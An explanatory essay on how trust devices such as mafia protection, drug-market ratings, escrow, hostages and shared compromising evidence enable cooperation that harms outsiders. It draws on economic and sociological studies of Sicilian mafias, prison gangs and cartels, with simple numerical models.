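# Criminal organizations and illicit markets as evidence that trust infrastructure enables harmful cooperation

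## The trust problem in a deal and the people outside it

Trust infrastructure is any lasting arrangement that lets people rely on each other's promises. Examples include courts that enforce contracts, star ratings on shopping sites, and lawyers who hold a house buyer's deposit until the sale goes through. Without such arrangements, many trades that would benefit both sides never happen, because one side has to go first and has no good reason to expect the other to follow.

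Offenders face the same difficulty in a worse form. An importer who pays for cocaine and receives nothing cannot sue the supplier, and a building contractor cannot sue a rival who breaks a secret agreement about who will win a tender. People in illegal trades therefore rely on substitutes for the courts, such as mafiosi who punish cheats for a fee and websites where anonymous customers rate drug dealers.

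These substitutes are the main evidence for the broader claim that tools for making cooperation credible also make it easier to organize harm to outsiders. Insiders are the parties to a deal, and outsiders are the people it affects who did not agree to it. Cooperation is harmful when insiders gain from it but outsiders lose more than insiders gain.

Hardly anyone would dispute that a tool for helping any two people trust each other will sometimes help two thieves. A stronger version of the claim is that such tools can do more harm than good. Whether they do depends on how many of the deals they make possible are harmful and how much harm those deals do.

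### Origins of the claim

The economist Thomas Schelling set out the basic economics of organized crime in the United States in an appendix to the President's Commission on Law Enforcement and Administration of Justice's *Task Force Report* (1967). He wrote that economists had studied steel and aluminium closely but neglected racketeering, although many of the same business principles apply to both. Like lawful businesses, criminal ones need credit, advice, premises and a way to enforce contracts. Schelling suggested that large criminal firms might meet some of these needs by keeping the peace, setting rules, arbitrating disputes and punishing people who broke ranks, and might then use that position to shut competitors out. *What Is the Business of Organized Crime?* (Schelling, 1976) builds on this last point by defining organized crime as monopoly maintained through extortion.

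The sociologist Diego Gambetta (2000) states the claim most bluntly in *Mafia*, a chapter first published in 1988 in a book about how people build and lose trust. He describes the mafia as a case where "the public interest lies in collapsing rather than building internal trust and cooperation". Gambetta credits the idea to Schelling and uses it as a premise, without arguing for it separately. His own subject is how the mafia lives off the distrust around it. Schelling was more divided than the credit suggests, since in his 1967 paper he thought the public might be better off if some crimes were better organized.

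Some thirty years later the idea appeared in research on artificial intelligence. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) set out an agenda for building machines that cooperate well with people and with each other. They warned that people who get better at cooperating may harm those they leave out. Their first example was that cryptocurrencies, the dark web (sites reachable only through anonymizing software) and the reputation systems that go with them help criminals cooperate and can be socially harmful. They still expected large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill to do good on balance.

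In *Order without Law*, Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten (2017) analysed transactions on an online market for illegal drugs. Sellers with better ratings charged higher prices and sold faster. This is good evidence for the part of the claim about trust, that ratings gave anonymous strangers a reason to behave without legal enforcement. But sellers' prices don't measure the harm to their customers' families or neighbours, so evidence for that harm has to come from elsewhere.

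### The delivery condition

In a simple model of the trust problem, a buyer and a seller agree on a price, and the buyer pays first. The seller can then deliver the goods, at a cost of *c*, or send nothing. If he sends nothing, he saves *c*, but with probability *q* other people find out and he loses *L*. The loss might be future customers, a forfeited deposit or a broken leg.

The seller's expected loss from cheating is *q* times *L*. He does better by delivering only if

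*c* ≤ *qL*.

The price does not affect the seller's choice, because he keeps it whether or not he delivers. The buyer can work this out before she pays. If *c* is larger than *qL*, she expects to receive nothing, so she does not buy. Both of them lose by that, including a seller who would have liked to make an honest profit but cannot prove that he would deliver. He lacks a credible commitment, which is a promise that others believe because the person who made it would lose by breaking it.

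Suppose the goods are worth 120 to the buyer and cost the seller 60 to deliver, and that being exposed as a cheat would cost him 200. If the chance of exposure, *q*, is 0.2, the expected penalty for cheating is 40, less than the 60 he saves, so he would cheat and no deal takes place. If *q* is 0.5, the expected penalty is 100, so he delivers, the buyer pays, and together they gain 60, the goods' value to her minus their cost to him. At a price of 90, each gains 30. The deal becomes possible once *q* reaches 0.3. If *q* stays at 0.2, raising the penalty to 300 would also make it possible.

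Trust infrastructure raises *q* or *L*, and offenders use four main devices for this. An enforcer finds and hurts cheats for a living, which raises both. A hostage is anything of value that one party places in the other's power, such as a compromising secret, and it raises *L* because the other party can destroy or reveal it. A reputation system records and shares how people behaved in past deals, so a cheat is more likely to be found out and loses more customers when he is. In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's payment until the goods arrive or somebody settles the dispute.

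Escrow fits the model slightly differently because the seller has not yet received the money. If he sends nothing, he almost certainly loses the whole price. With a price of 90 and a delivery cost of 60, he would save 60 but lose 90, so he delivers even if nobody would ever hear about the fraud. The third party could still run off with the money, so the buyer now has to trust the third party instead of the seller.

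Only the seller can cheat in the model, whereas a real buyer can pay in forged notes or lie about a parcel. Enforcement in the model is also free, but an enforcer who demanded more than 60 would again prevent the deal. The buyer also has to know *q* and *L* roughly. If she thinks the chance of exposure is 0.5 when it is 0.2, she pays and the seller keeps her money. None of this changes the basic comparison, but a device can fail because people misjudge it.

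### Adding the outsiders

The delivery condition contains no term for anyone outside the deal. Whatever the sale does to a third person, the seller still compares *c* with *qL*, so a device that raises *qL* makes harmful sales possible as well as harmless ones. The claim rests on this point and assumes only that ratings or escrow work for whoever uses them, not that they are especially suited to crime.

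| Chance of exposure | Expected penalty | Outcome | Insiders' gain | Outsiders' loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 | no deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | deal | 60 | 0 | +60 |
| 0.5 | 100 | deal | 60 | 150 | −90 |

The two deals in the table look identical to the people making them, but one raises total welfare by 60 and the other lowers it by 90. In the harmful deal, total welfare would have been higher if the buyer and seller had kept distrusting each other.

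Any tool open to the public will enable both deals that harm outsiders and deals that don't, so its overall effect depends on the mix. Suppose a new rating site makes possible 100 deals that would not otherwise have happened. Insiders gain 60 on each, or 6,000 in total. If outsiders lose 150 on each of 40 deals, they also lose 6,000, and the site's net effect is zero. If more than 40% of the new deals are harmful, the site does net harm. This break-even share is the insiders' gain per deal divided by the outsiders' loss per harmful deal, here 60/150.

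The harm caused by a rating site should include only harm from deals that would not have happened without it. If a smuggler uses the site to trade with a cousin he would have traded with anyway, that deal does not count.

The 40% break-even share depends heavily on the chosen numbers. If a harmful deal does 300 in harm to outsiders, the share falls to 20%, and if it does 6,000, the share falls to 1%. If the harm is only 75, the share rises to 80%, and below 60 no mix of deals can do net damage. A tool that mostly helps honest people can therefore still do net harm if the rare abuse is severe enough, while one popular with petty offenders can do net good.

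The arithmetic also involves a moral choice, because it counts a criminal's profit as a gain like any other. Giving that profit no weight removes the 60 that insiders earn on each harmful deal and lowers the break-even share to about 29%.

### How outsiders lose

The 150 in the example stands for quite different injuries, and the differences matter because some are much easier for victims to notice and resist than others.

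Cartels overcharge their customers. A cartel is a group of sellers who agree to fix prices, share out customers or limit output. Each member would like the others to keep the price up while he undercuts them, so the members have a trust problem among themselves. Schelling's paper for the President's Commission describes garment makers who agree on prices and hire thugs to enforce the agreement. He also imagined a nonviolent arrangement in which all the bars in a town sign exclusive contracts with a beer wholesaler that they jointly own, and the wholesaler charges them an inflated price. No bar can then profit from selling cheap beer, because every bar pays the inflated price, and the owners get the money back as dividends. The bar owners are the insiders in this deal, and the drinkers they overcharge are the outsiders.

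Much of an overcharge is a transfer from customers to sellers. If a cartel adds $10 to the price and customers still buy 100 units, sellers gain $1,000 and those customers lose it. The total harm exceeds the gain because other customers stop buying. They go without something they value at more than it costs to produce, and no seller profits from their loss. For a modest price rise, this extra loss can be small compared with the transfer, so a reader who cares about fairness will worry more about cartels than the net loss would suggest.

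Direct predation covers deals made solely to take from somebody else. Robbers who agree to split the proceeds are cooperating, and so are the members of a fraud ring. Schelling analyzed a case from Senate hearings about Miami, where a syndicate sold racing news by wire to illegal bookmakers. The service cost less than 5% of the bookmakers' net income, but the syndicate took about half of that income. The bookmakers were really paying to be left alone, and the local police intimidated them in return for a share. The syndicate and the police were the insiders in that bargain. The bookmakers were outsiders to it, although they were criminals themselves and insiders to every bet they took. Schelling thought the bookmakers could probably pass most of the tribute on to their customers if gamblers budgeted a fixed amount for betting and paid little attention to the bookmakers' margin.

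Predation usually destroys value as well as transferring it. A stolen watch is worth less to the thief than to its owner, and people who expect to be robbed spend money on locks, guards and taxis. Schelling noted that crime statistics measure these losses badly. If the streets became so dangerous that nobody walked, street crime could disappear, yet residents would be far worse off.

A consensual trade can also have side effects that harm outsiders, even when buyer and seller are both content. Schelling's example was venereal disease, which prostitutes' customers carry home to people who had no part in the transaction. In *Crime and Economics*, a talk on the same material, he added the crimes that poor addicts commit to pay for drugs and the corruption of police whom sellers bribe, sometimes to drive out competitors. Harm to the drug user does not count here, because the user is an insider.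 This is a limit of the definition, and anyone who thinks that addiction undermines consent will want to define insiders differently.

Side effects are the hardest of these harms to attribute to trust between buyers and sellers. Schelling blamed many of them on the prohibition that creates a black market, since it keeps out law-abiding competitors and gives the remaining sellers a reason to bribe the police. An illegal sale also need not harm any outsider. His 1967 list of black markets included contraceptives, which some American states still banned. A device that helped customers buy them safely would have enabled more crime without obviously harming anyone else.

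### Organization as a restraint

So far the model treats the outsiders' loss as fixed, with trust only deciding whether the deal takes place. Schelling's doubts about disorganized crime give a reason to question that assumption. A hijacker working alone may kill a truck driver to get rid of a witness. The killing brings public outrage and more police, but the hijacker has little reason to consider these consequences because they fall mostly on other criminals. A criminal monopoly or trade association would suffer all of them, so it would have a reason to stop him. Schelling compared this to whaling, where everyone in the industry wants the whales to survive but no single captain gains by sparing one.

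In the example, discipline that cut the outsiders' loss from 150 to 50 would raise the total from −90 to +10. More cooperation among offenders would then mean less harm from each offence, though perhaps also more offences.

The argument applies fairly narrowly, and Schelling himself called it important but not decisive. A criminal organization will restrain its members only where harming outsiders also hurts the organization. Murder does, because it attracts detectives, but overcharging mostly doesn't. The President's Commission observed that a conspiracy might add a cent to the price of a loaf of bread and the shopper would have no way of knowing why. A cartel that hides its overcharge that well has no reason to moderate it, and better discipline among its members just makes the high price last longer. By Schelling's own reasoning, then, organization should reduce conspicuous violence but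 do little for the people it quietly overcharges.

### Why crime is an informative case

In lawful trade, several kinds of trust infrastructure operate at once. A shopper who buys a camera from a highly rated online seller can also complain to her card company or, as a last resort, go to court. If the camera arrives, it is hard to know which of these safeguards kept the seller honest. Przepiorka and colleagues made this point about earlier research on reputation, most of which used small experiments or data from online markets inside working legal systems.

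No judge will order a heroin dealer to deliver or a cartel member to keep his price up, so if such deals happen regularly, something else must be sustaining them, and researchers can look for it. The problem is especially stark in online drug markets. Holtkamp, Duxbury and Haynie point out in *Reputational Returns in Online Illegal Drug Trade* that buyers there are anonymous and cannot inspect the product before paying, and they consider these markets ideal for studying reputation because the risk is high. In the terms of the model, *qL* starts close to zero, so any device that raises it has a good chance of measurably affecting sales.

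A lawful shop wants its record of past deals to be as complete and public as possible, while a smuggler knows that the same record could convict him. Offenders will therefore pass up some devices that would work well in lawful trade, and the ones they do use may look weaker than they are. But legislators ban many trades because they think them harmful, so a sample of illegal deals probably contains more harmful ones than a sample of all deals, which biases the evidence in the other direction. The share of harmful deals on a drug market should not be compared with the 40% line to judge rating systems in general.

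People can lack access to courts for reasons other than crime. In *On the Economics of Organized Crime*, Kumar and Skaperdas (2008) trace mafias and gangs to places where state control is weak, either because of a prohibition or because geography, ethnicity or social standing cuts people off from the authorities. A Sicilian landowner with a legal herd of cattle could have as little reliable legal protection as a smuggler. They argue that the core function of organized crime in such places is to sell protection, both against real dangers and against dangers the sellers create.

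## Mafias as sellers of protection and enforcement

Sicilian mafiosi are the best-studied sellers of private protection, meaning the enforcement of property rights and agreements by someone other than the state. Leopoldo Franchetti, a Tuscan landowner who travelled around the island, described their trade in an 1876 study of Sicilian politics. Gambetta turned that description into an economic theory in his 1988 chapter and developed it in *The Sicilian Mafia: The Business of Private Protection* (1993).

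### From distrust to an industry

Franchetti started from the courts, which Sicilians could not count on for fairness or protection, either under Spanish rule or in the first years of the Italian state. When people cannot predict whether a court will punish a broken promise, they become wary of private agreements too, and deal mostly with relatives and friends. An ambitious man there gains more by getting rid of his rivals than by offering better goods.

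Distrust alone did not produce a mafia. Gambetta noted that mafias grew up where some people had a real chance of getting rich, including Palermo, Naples, and the thriving small-farm districts and large absentee-owned estates of western Sicily. Desperately poor villages had plenty of distrust, but the rewards were too small for anyone to make a career of violence.

Where the rewards were larger, violent men found customers in every class for a business that Franchetti called the "industry of violence". Landowners wanted safety from bandits, and traders wanted insurance against being cheated or help in driving off competitors. Most of these customers dealt in lawful goods such as cattle, land and water. Mafiosi also enforced price agreements, for example among millers near Palermo.

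The main asset in this industry is a reputation for violence. Actual violence invites revenge and attracts the police, so an enforcer does best when people believe his threats and he seldom has to carry them out. Many mafiosi committed a few violent acts early in their careers and then relied on the reputation those acts earned them. *Land Reform, the Market for Protection* (Bandiera 2002) quotes an estate manager whose cattle thefts stopped once the farm hired a mafioso as its guard. The guard drew a yearly salary and rarely inspected anything, but just let it be known that he was watching the estate.

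### A horse sale in Naples

Gambetta's main example is a Neapolitan coachman's complaint from 1863. The coachman had bought a horse that slipped on hills, feared bells and had crashed into a flock of sheep the day before. He blamed this on the jailing of the camorrista who used to control the horse market. The camorrista, a member of Naples's equivalent of the mafia, had checked the sales and taken a tip from both buyer and seller.

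A horse dealer knows much more about his animals than a customer does, so even an honest dealer may struggle to sell a good horse at a fair price. A camorrista, a member of the Neapolitan Camorra, can solve this problem by guaranteeing the sale if both sides fear him. The buyer pays him to avoid getting a bad horse, and the seller pays him because there might be no sale without the guarantee. All three would gain if the arrangement affected no one else.

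When a market has several dealers, one who tips the camorrista may also be paying to take customers from the others. Customers distrust all the dealers equally, so they buy from whichever one the camorrista vouches for.

The coachman also mentioned, as a point in the camorrista's favour, that the same man had helped him sell a blind horse as a good one the year before. The coachman and the camorrista were insiders in that arrangement, while the buyer was an outsider despite being a party to the sale.

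### Why the guarantor keeps his clients few

Gambetta gives several reasons why a guarantor doesn't vouch for every dealer, collect a fee from each and let customers choose on price and quality. Once customers believed that the whole market was safe, any single dealer could stop paying and still benefit. The guarantor would also have to watch every sale, because one bad horse sold without his knowledge would damage his name. Above all, if a customer attributed her good horse to the dealer's honesty, she might trust the dealer directly next time, and the guarantor would lose his business.

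The guarantor sells what Gambetta calls a positional good, one that a person can enjoy only to the extent that others go without. Ordinary trust tends to grow as people use it, but here more trust for one horse dealer means less for the next. Dealers without a guarantor gain little by offering better horses or lower prices, so they have to find their own protector or become violent themselves.

Gambetta offers two explanations for the blind horse. The buyer may have been a passing customer who was not worth protecting, or the camorrista may have wanted everybody to see what happens to people who buy without him. Gambetta writes that a mafioso has an interest in "regulated injections of distrust into the market", since they increase demand for what he sells. One coachman's story can't show which explanation is right, but the incentive is clear, because a mafioso would have no income from guarantees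 if people could trust each other without him.

Mafia protection complicates the simple model of trust, in which an enforcer raises the expected penalty for cheating and more deals take place. A mafioso raises the penalty for cheating his clients, but he may lower it for cheating anyone else. The number of honest deals in the market could then fall, even though each client is better off with protection than without it.

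### Landowners and their neighbours

Bandiera, an economist, found a similar problem in the protection of land. Sicilian barons kept private armies to guard their fields until feudalism officially ended in 1812. By 1860 the number of large landowners had risen from about 2,000 to 20,000, but the whole island usually had fewer than 350 policemen. Landowners and labourers lived in towns, so cattle stood unattended at night. Many peasants turned to banditry when they had no work, and some landowners hired the most violent bandits to keep the others away.

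A guard who frightens thieves off one estate may send them to the next. Bandiera compares this to car alarms. If one of two identical cars has an alarm, thieves prefer the other, but if both have one, neither owner gains an advantage. Protection is therefore worth most to a landowner when his neighbours don't have it.

In her model, land with a total income of *Y* is divided equally among *n* owners. Thieves take everything from an owner who has no protection. The mafia can protect at most a share *π* of the total income. If *k* owners are left without protection, each of the others loses his income with probability

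1 − *πn*/(*n* − *k*),

or with probability zero if this expression is negative. The owners offer the mafia payments, which can depend on who else gets protection, and the mafia then chooses the set of clients that pays it the most.

Suppose ten owners each have an income of 10, and the mafia can protect 80% of the total. If all ten buy protection, thieves take 20 and each owner can expect to keep 8 before paying the mafia. If one owner is left out, he loses all 10, so thieves take only 10 from the other nine, who keep about 8.9 each. The nine together gain 8 from his exclusion, so they would pay the mafia up to 8 to leave him out. To get protection he has to match that 8, which is all the protection is worth to him. Every owner is in the same position, so the mafia collects 80 and the owners keep nothing.

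Competition is weaker when there are fewer owners. In every row of the table, total income is 100 and the protected share is 80%, so thieves take 20.

| Number of owners | Each owner pays | Mafia's income | Owners keep in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 0 |
| 10 | 8 | 80 | 0 |

A single owner pays nothing because he has no neighbours to outbid and because Bandiera assumes that protection costs the mafia almost nothing to supply. In general, the mafia's income is (*n* − 1)(1 − *π*)*Y* until the number of owners, *n*, reaches 1/(1 − *π*), which is five here. After that it stays at *πY*. Dividing the same land among more owners therefore raises the mafia's income up to that threshold, even though there is no more property to guard.

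Bandiera concludes that landowners as a class would have done better if nobody had hired the mafia. Her conclusion depends on a variation of the basic model, mentioned in a note, in which thieves take only part of the income if nobody has guards. In the basic model, owners without protection lose everything, so they could hardly do worse by hiring the mafia. Suppose thieves would take half of each owner's income of 10. Without the mafia, each of the ten owners would keep 5. But any one of them could hope to keep all 10 by hiring a guard while the others did not, so each has a reason to hire one. Once they all have, the advantage disappears, and the owners lose to fees whatever the thieves leave them. No owner can escape by refusing alone, because thieves would then target his estate.

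The mafia also has a reason to leave some theft unpunished. Bandiera shows that its income is highest when it protects a share (*n* − 1)/*n* of the total, or 90% with ten owners, which brings in 90. If it protected 95%, its income would fall to 45, because owners would have so little to fear from thieves that they would pay much less to have a neighbour excluded. She adds that the mafia might commission some thefts itself, which resembles Gambetta's idea of injecting distrust.

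All of this assumes that the number of thieves is fixed. If guards made theft so unprofitable that bandits gave it up, one owner's protection would help his neighbours. Bandiera cites a model by the economist Herschel Grossman in which protection has this effect, and in which people may prefer even a predatory king to guarding themselves separately. Whether private protection harms outsiders therefore depends partly on whether it deters thieves or only sends them to other targets. Bandiera thinks that in Sicily it mostly sent them to other targets, because poverty and unemployment kept up the supply of bandits.

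### Land reform and lemons

Bandiera tested the model with an 1881 parliamentary survey of 70 towns in western Sicily. Mayors had reported whether most local land was in small, medium or large holdings, and prosecutors had described how active the mafia was. Mafia activity was more than limited in 28 of the 55 towns with small or medium holdings, but in only 3 of the 15 with mostly large estates. On a scale from 0 to 3, activity was about 0.7 points higher in the towns with small or medium holdings, and about 0.6 points higher after she controlled for province and the share of land under vines.

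The pattern fits the theory but leaves a lot unexplained. Prosecutors reported no mafia in 22 of the towns with divided land, and land division by itself accounted for only 6% of the variation in mafia activity. Bandiera also points out that large landowners may have been better at lobbying for police. Towns with many small owners would then have had worse policing, and more mafiosi, even if the owners never competed for protection.

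*Origins of the Sicilian Mafia* (Dimico, Isopi and Olsson, 2012) gives more weight to citrus fruit. Foreign demand for Sicilian lemons boomed after navies adopted lemon juice against scurvy. A grove was expensive to plant and took years to bear fruit, and a thief could strip hundreds of ripe lemons from it in one night. Growers had large profits to protect and no reliable police, so they hired mafiosi.

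The three economists went back to the original survey answers and assembled data on 143 towns across the island. Local judges named the mafia as the main source of crime in 51 of them. Towns that grew citrus were about 20 percentage points more likely to be among these. Since mafiosi might have influenced what farmers planted, the economists also predicted citrus growing from the length of the frost-free season, which mafiosi could not control. This raised the estimate to 54 percentage points, which is right only if frost affected the mafia solely through citrus growing.

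The economists first presented the result as a challenge to Bandiera's explanation and later as a complement to it. Mafias were more common in towns where mayors said that land reform had worked. But the division of land made no significant difference once the economists controlled for the reforms, and large plantations were associated with more mafia activity. These findings fit poorly with Bandiera's argument that many small owners bid up the price of protection. They fit better with an older explanation, which she attributes to Franchetti and to Gambetta's 1993 book, that the end of feudalism left the barons' armed guards free to sell their services to anyone.

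Both sets of data support the idea that mafiosi did well where people had valuable property and little help from the state, but neither shows that guards drove thieves onto other people's land, which is how protecting one owner would harm his neighbours.

### Protection or extortion

An obvious objection is that "protection" is just a polite word for extortion. A shopkeeper who pays a man not to burn down his shop has not bought a service in any useful sense.

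Franchetti had already noticed that protection and extortion are hard to separate. A landowner who paid a mafioso both escaped his hostility and gained his friendship, which could bring real advantages, such as help against a competitor. Bandiera argues that mafiosi first provided a service to the upper classes and then used the reputation they had gained to extort money from others. On her account, the landowners' demand for guards helped to create the threat. In 1874 a Sicilian magistrate likewise complained to the Ministry of Justice that the mafia grew stronger as more people turned to it for help.

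Asking the customers doesn't settle the matter either. The coachman who sincerely wanted his camorrista back was comparing life under protection with life as the only unprotected man in a dishonest market, which the camorrista may have helped to keep dishonest. A better comparison would be with a market in which nobody sold protection, but no customer had ever seen one. According to Gambetta, the people who most disliked the mafia also tended to emigrate, so those who stayed were more willing to live with it.

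Gambetta accepts much of the objection. He says the trust that mafiosi provide "is perhaps no trust at all", and describes their business as exploiting distrust. His theory requires only that a client gets something for his money, such as a sound horse or an estate that thieves avoid, not that mafiosi are useful to society.

Still, the objection limits what mafias can show about trust infrastructure in general. Some of the harm they do comes from deals that their enforcement makes possible, such as the sale of the blind horse. The rest comes from threats, or from the distrust that keeps customers coming. A guarantor who couldn't hurt anyone would have trouble causing harm in either of these ways.

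### Prison gangs in California

If Gambetta is right, similar enforcers should appear outside Italy wherever people have profitable deals to make and no court to enforce them. Skarbek (2011), in *Governance and Prison Gangs*, found one in Los Angeles. The Mexican Mafia is a prison gang with no connection to Sicily, yet it taxes Hispanic drug dealers on the street. They pay because the gang controls much of what happens to inmates in the county jails, where dealers expect to end up eventually. A dealer who refuses to pay risks a beating once he is jailed.

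A Mises Institute commentary on Skarbek's article puts the tax at 10–30% of a dealer's revenue. A gang that takes a percentage earns more when dealers sell more. If the tax is 20% and a dealer's monthly sales rise from $10,000 to $15,000 because a feud ends, the gang's income from him rises from $2,000 to $3,000. Skarbek argues that this gives the gang a reason to enforce deals, protect dealers' property and settle their disputes.

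In Los Angeles, extortion came first and led to protection, the reverse of the order Bandiera describes in Sicily. An enforcer who begins as an extortionist can still end up making his victims' business run more smoothly. That helps the dealers, but people who live near the drug trade may have to put up with more of it.

Skarbek relies on federal indictments and other legal documents. These are good evidence that the gang collects taxes and settles disputes, but they can't establish how many drug sales would have failed without the gang. Prosecutors also have little reason to record deals that went smoothly.

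The history of prisons offers another test, because private enforcers should be rare where inmates can keep order more easily without them. In an interview with the magazine Asterisk, *Why We Have Prison Gangs*, Skarbek said that California had prisons for more than a century without prison gangs. Inmates could enforce their own rules informally while they knew each other, but he argues in *Prison Gangs, Norms, and Organizations* that informal rules stop working when a prison becomes large and crowded. Nearly every new inmate in California now has to affiliate with a group under one of the big gangs.

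In *Covenants without the Sword*, Skarbek extended the comparison to Brazil, Bolivia, England and Scandinavia, and to women's prisons in California. He found that inmates create their own system of order when the official one is inadequate. The size and make-up of the prison population help explain whether they rely on ostracism or on gangs. As in Sicily, people turned to specialists in violence after other ways of enforcing promises had failed.

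Lessing reports in *A Hole at the Center of the State* that prison gangs also govern and tax street dealers in Brazil and Central America. He found that the gangs could increase or reduce crime, especially violence, since a gang that wants to tax dealers may also stop them from fighting. In his view, gang rule always weakens the state's authority.

### What mafias cost everyone else

The Italian regions with the strongest mafias are also the poorest, but poverty may have encouraged the mafias rather than resulted from them. Pinotti (2012), in *The Economic Costs of Organized Crime*, addressed this problem by studying Apulia and Basilicata, two southern regions that mafias reached late. Cigarette smugglers moved their routes to the Adriatic coast in the 1970s, and an earthquake in 1980 brought large sums of public money for rebuilding. The Italian authorities had also sent suspected mafiosi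 to live in both regions, hoping to cut them off from their organizations. These events were largely unrelated to the state of the local economies.

To estimate how Apulia and Basilicata would have developed without the mafia, Pinotti built an artificial comparison region from places with little mafia activity. He weighted them to match the two regions' economies in the 1950s as closely as possible, which gave a mix of 62% Abruzzo and 38% Molise. Output per person stayed almost identical in the real and artificial regions until the early 1970s. Then Apulia and Basilicata fell behind, and after about thirty years the gap had reached 16%. Their murder rate had matched the comparison region's, but in 1975 it was higher by 3 murders per 100,000 people.

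Electricity use fell even further behind than official output, so the lost business had not simply moved into the informal economy. Private investment dropped a couple of years after the violence began, which makes it less likely that an economic slump had attracted the mafias. Public investment gradually replaced it but was less productive.

The estimate rose to 20% when Pinotti left Molise out of the comparison and to 24% when he matched the regions over a longer period. He also applied the method to regions without a strong mafia, where it should have found no effect. One of them, Sardinia, fell even further behind its artificial twin than Apulia and Basilicata did, so a gap of this size can open up without a mafia, although this is unusual. Pinotti kept the 16% figure in his published article, *The economic costs of organised crime* (2015). Becker and Klößner repeated the analysis with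 other software in *Estimating the economic costs of organized crime by synthetic control methods* (2017), and their results differed only slightly.

The 16% covers everything the mafias did in these regions, including smuggling, extortion and the theft of earthquake relief. Pinotti didn't estimate how much of it came from enforcing other people's deals. He also compared Apulia and Basilicata with regions that had a working state and few mafiosi. *Economic Origins of the Sicilian Mafia* (2023) simulates what happens when the mafia disappears and no state replaces it. Output falls because bandits then rob the peasants freely, though output was higher under a strong state before the mafia existed. A mafia could be much worse than a decent police force but still better than no protection at all. The simulation illustrates this argument but doesn't prove it, because the simulated mafia controls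 bandits by design.

### How much crime needs a mafia

Reuter and Tonry (2020), in *Organized Crime*, think organized crime's reputation is exaggerated. They say that Pinotti's result depends on many arguable assumptions, and that nobody really knows what Sicily would look like without its mafia. Corruption would probably fall, but drug markets might become more violent. They cite a United Nations estimate that organized crime, very broadly defined, takes in $900 billion a year, or 1.5% of the world's output, and they consider even that generous. They find it hard to believe that organized crime does as much harm as ordinary theft and violence. However, a small global total could still include heavy losses in a few places, and Pinotti's estimate covers only two regions.

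They also argue that most illegal markets work without any large criminal organization. Even in Sicily, for example, migrant smugglers mostly operate in small groups that each handle one part of the business. *How Similar Are Modern Criminal Syndicates to Traditional Mafias?* (Reuter and Paoli, 2020) counts only five classic mafias: the Sicilian and American Cosa Nostras, the 'Ndrangheta of Calabria, the Chinese triads and the Japanese yakuza. All five have lasted at least a century, had thousands of members and settled disputes for people outside their ranks. The big Colombian and Mexican drug traffickers are rich and extremely violent but seldom offer such services. Reuter and Paoli see the São Paulo prison gang Primeiro Comando da Capital as the newer group most like a mafia, because it runs an alternative justice system in parts of Brazil.

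Reuter and Tonry nevertheless accept the mechanism behind the general claim. They write that effective dispute settlement makes illegal goods cheaper to supply, and so may increase how much criminals sell. They also mention the economist James Buchanan's opposing argument that a criminal monopoly would raise the price of harmful goods and so reduce their use. A mafia's net effect on an illegal trade depends on which of these effects is stronger, but they don't measure either.

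The Netherlands shows that a drug trade can grow large without a mafia to police it. Reuter and Tonry describe the country as the main entry point for cocaine and heroin into Europe, but say it has only a modest organized crime problem. Many traffickers there must have found other reasons to trust each other.

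## Compromising information and family ties as guarantees

Some cocaine traffickers guaranteed their deals with hostages. Giacomo Lauro, a state witness, told Italian anti-mafia investigators in 1992 that Colombian suppliers used to send members of their own group to Europe, where they would be killed if the group broke its promises. The suppliers' Calabrian partners sent hostages to Colombia in return. Gambetta and Przepiorka (2019), in *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy*, quote this testimony as a late example of an old practice. Until the early modern period, Europeans often exchanged hostages to secure truces and peace treaties.

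Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained why anyone would volunteer a hostage. He noticed that textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract, so "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". Offering a hostage gives the same power to people who can't use the courts.

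Schelling's example was a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the man will go to the police. The prisoner would gladly promise to keep quiet, but once he is free he has no reason to keep his word. If he has committed a crime, he can confess it to the kidnapper, who could then expose him. If he hasn't, he might commit one in front of the kidnapper.

### Evidence as a hostage

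Gambetta applied this idea to working criminals in *Codes of the Underworld* (2009), which has a chapter called "Information as Hostage". He argued that offenders looking for accomplices face a "villain's paradox", because the people most willing to join a crime may also be the most likely to cheat their partners.

Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and trustworthiness in the villain's dilemma*, found some support for the paradox in a laboratory experiment. Groups of six played 30 rounds in which pairs could cheat the experimenters together but also double-cross each other. People who had been dishonest in earlier solo tasks made less trustworthy partners. Joint cheating went badly when people knew little about each other's past behaviour, but it went better when they could all see each other's records.

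Gambetta suggested that offenders can also guarantee their cooperation by exchanging compromising information, and he found examples in corrupt networks and among paedophiles online. If two officials each hold proof of the other's bribes, neither can safely betray the other. Gambetta and Przepiorka point out that information is easier to hide and move than a prisoner and can secure a single deal between people who will never meet again. The partners also don't need a mafioso, because the police, without knowing it, enforce the bargain by punishing a partner who is exposed.

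A partner stays loyal if

*g* < *pL*,

where *g* is his gain from betrayal, *L* is his loss from exposure, and *p* is the chance that betrayal leads to exposure. This is the same comparison that a seller makes when he decides whether to deliver. Suppose one of the officials could keep $50,000 that belongs to his partner, and that a conviction would cost him the equivalent of $200,000. If his partner would certainly report him and the police act on 80% of reports, his expected loss is $160,000, so he hands over the money.

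The evidence is a weaker guarantee if the police might find it without the partner's help. If they have a 75% chance of discovering the bribes anyway, loyalty protects the official only in the remaining 25% of cases. The threat then adds only $40,000 to his expected loss, so he does better by keeping the $50,000. Gambetta and Przepiorka conclude that compromising information works best where the authorities reliably punish offences reported to them but rarely look for offences themselves.

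### Threats that would convict both partners

The example so far assumes that the cheated official would certainly report his partner, but if he took the same bribes, he would probably go to prison too. If the cheat thinks there is only a 20% chance that his partner would report him anyway, his expected loss falls to 20% of $160,000, or $32,000, and he keeps the money. The threat deters him only if he thinks the chance is above about 31%.

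Schelling saw this as a general weakness of threats that would hurt both sides if carried out. Once such a threat has failed, the person who made it has no reason to carry it out, and the other side can foresee this. He may get around the problem by staking his reputation on following through, or by seeming vengeful enough to ruin himself. In a money dispute, evidence of a crime is a better hostage if the person holding it took no part in the crime. Even then, he will hesitate to use it if his partner holds something equally damaging about him.

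Joint guilt is a better guarantee of silence. Schelling's kidnapper would expose his prisoner only after the prisoner had gone to the police, when the kidnapper might already be under arrest and have little left to lose. Accomplices have a further reason to keep quiet, because reporting the crime means confessing to their own part in it.

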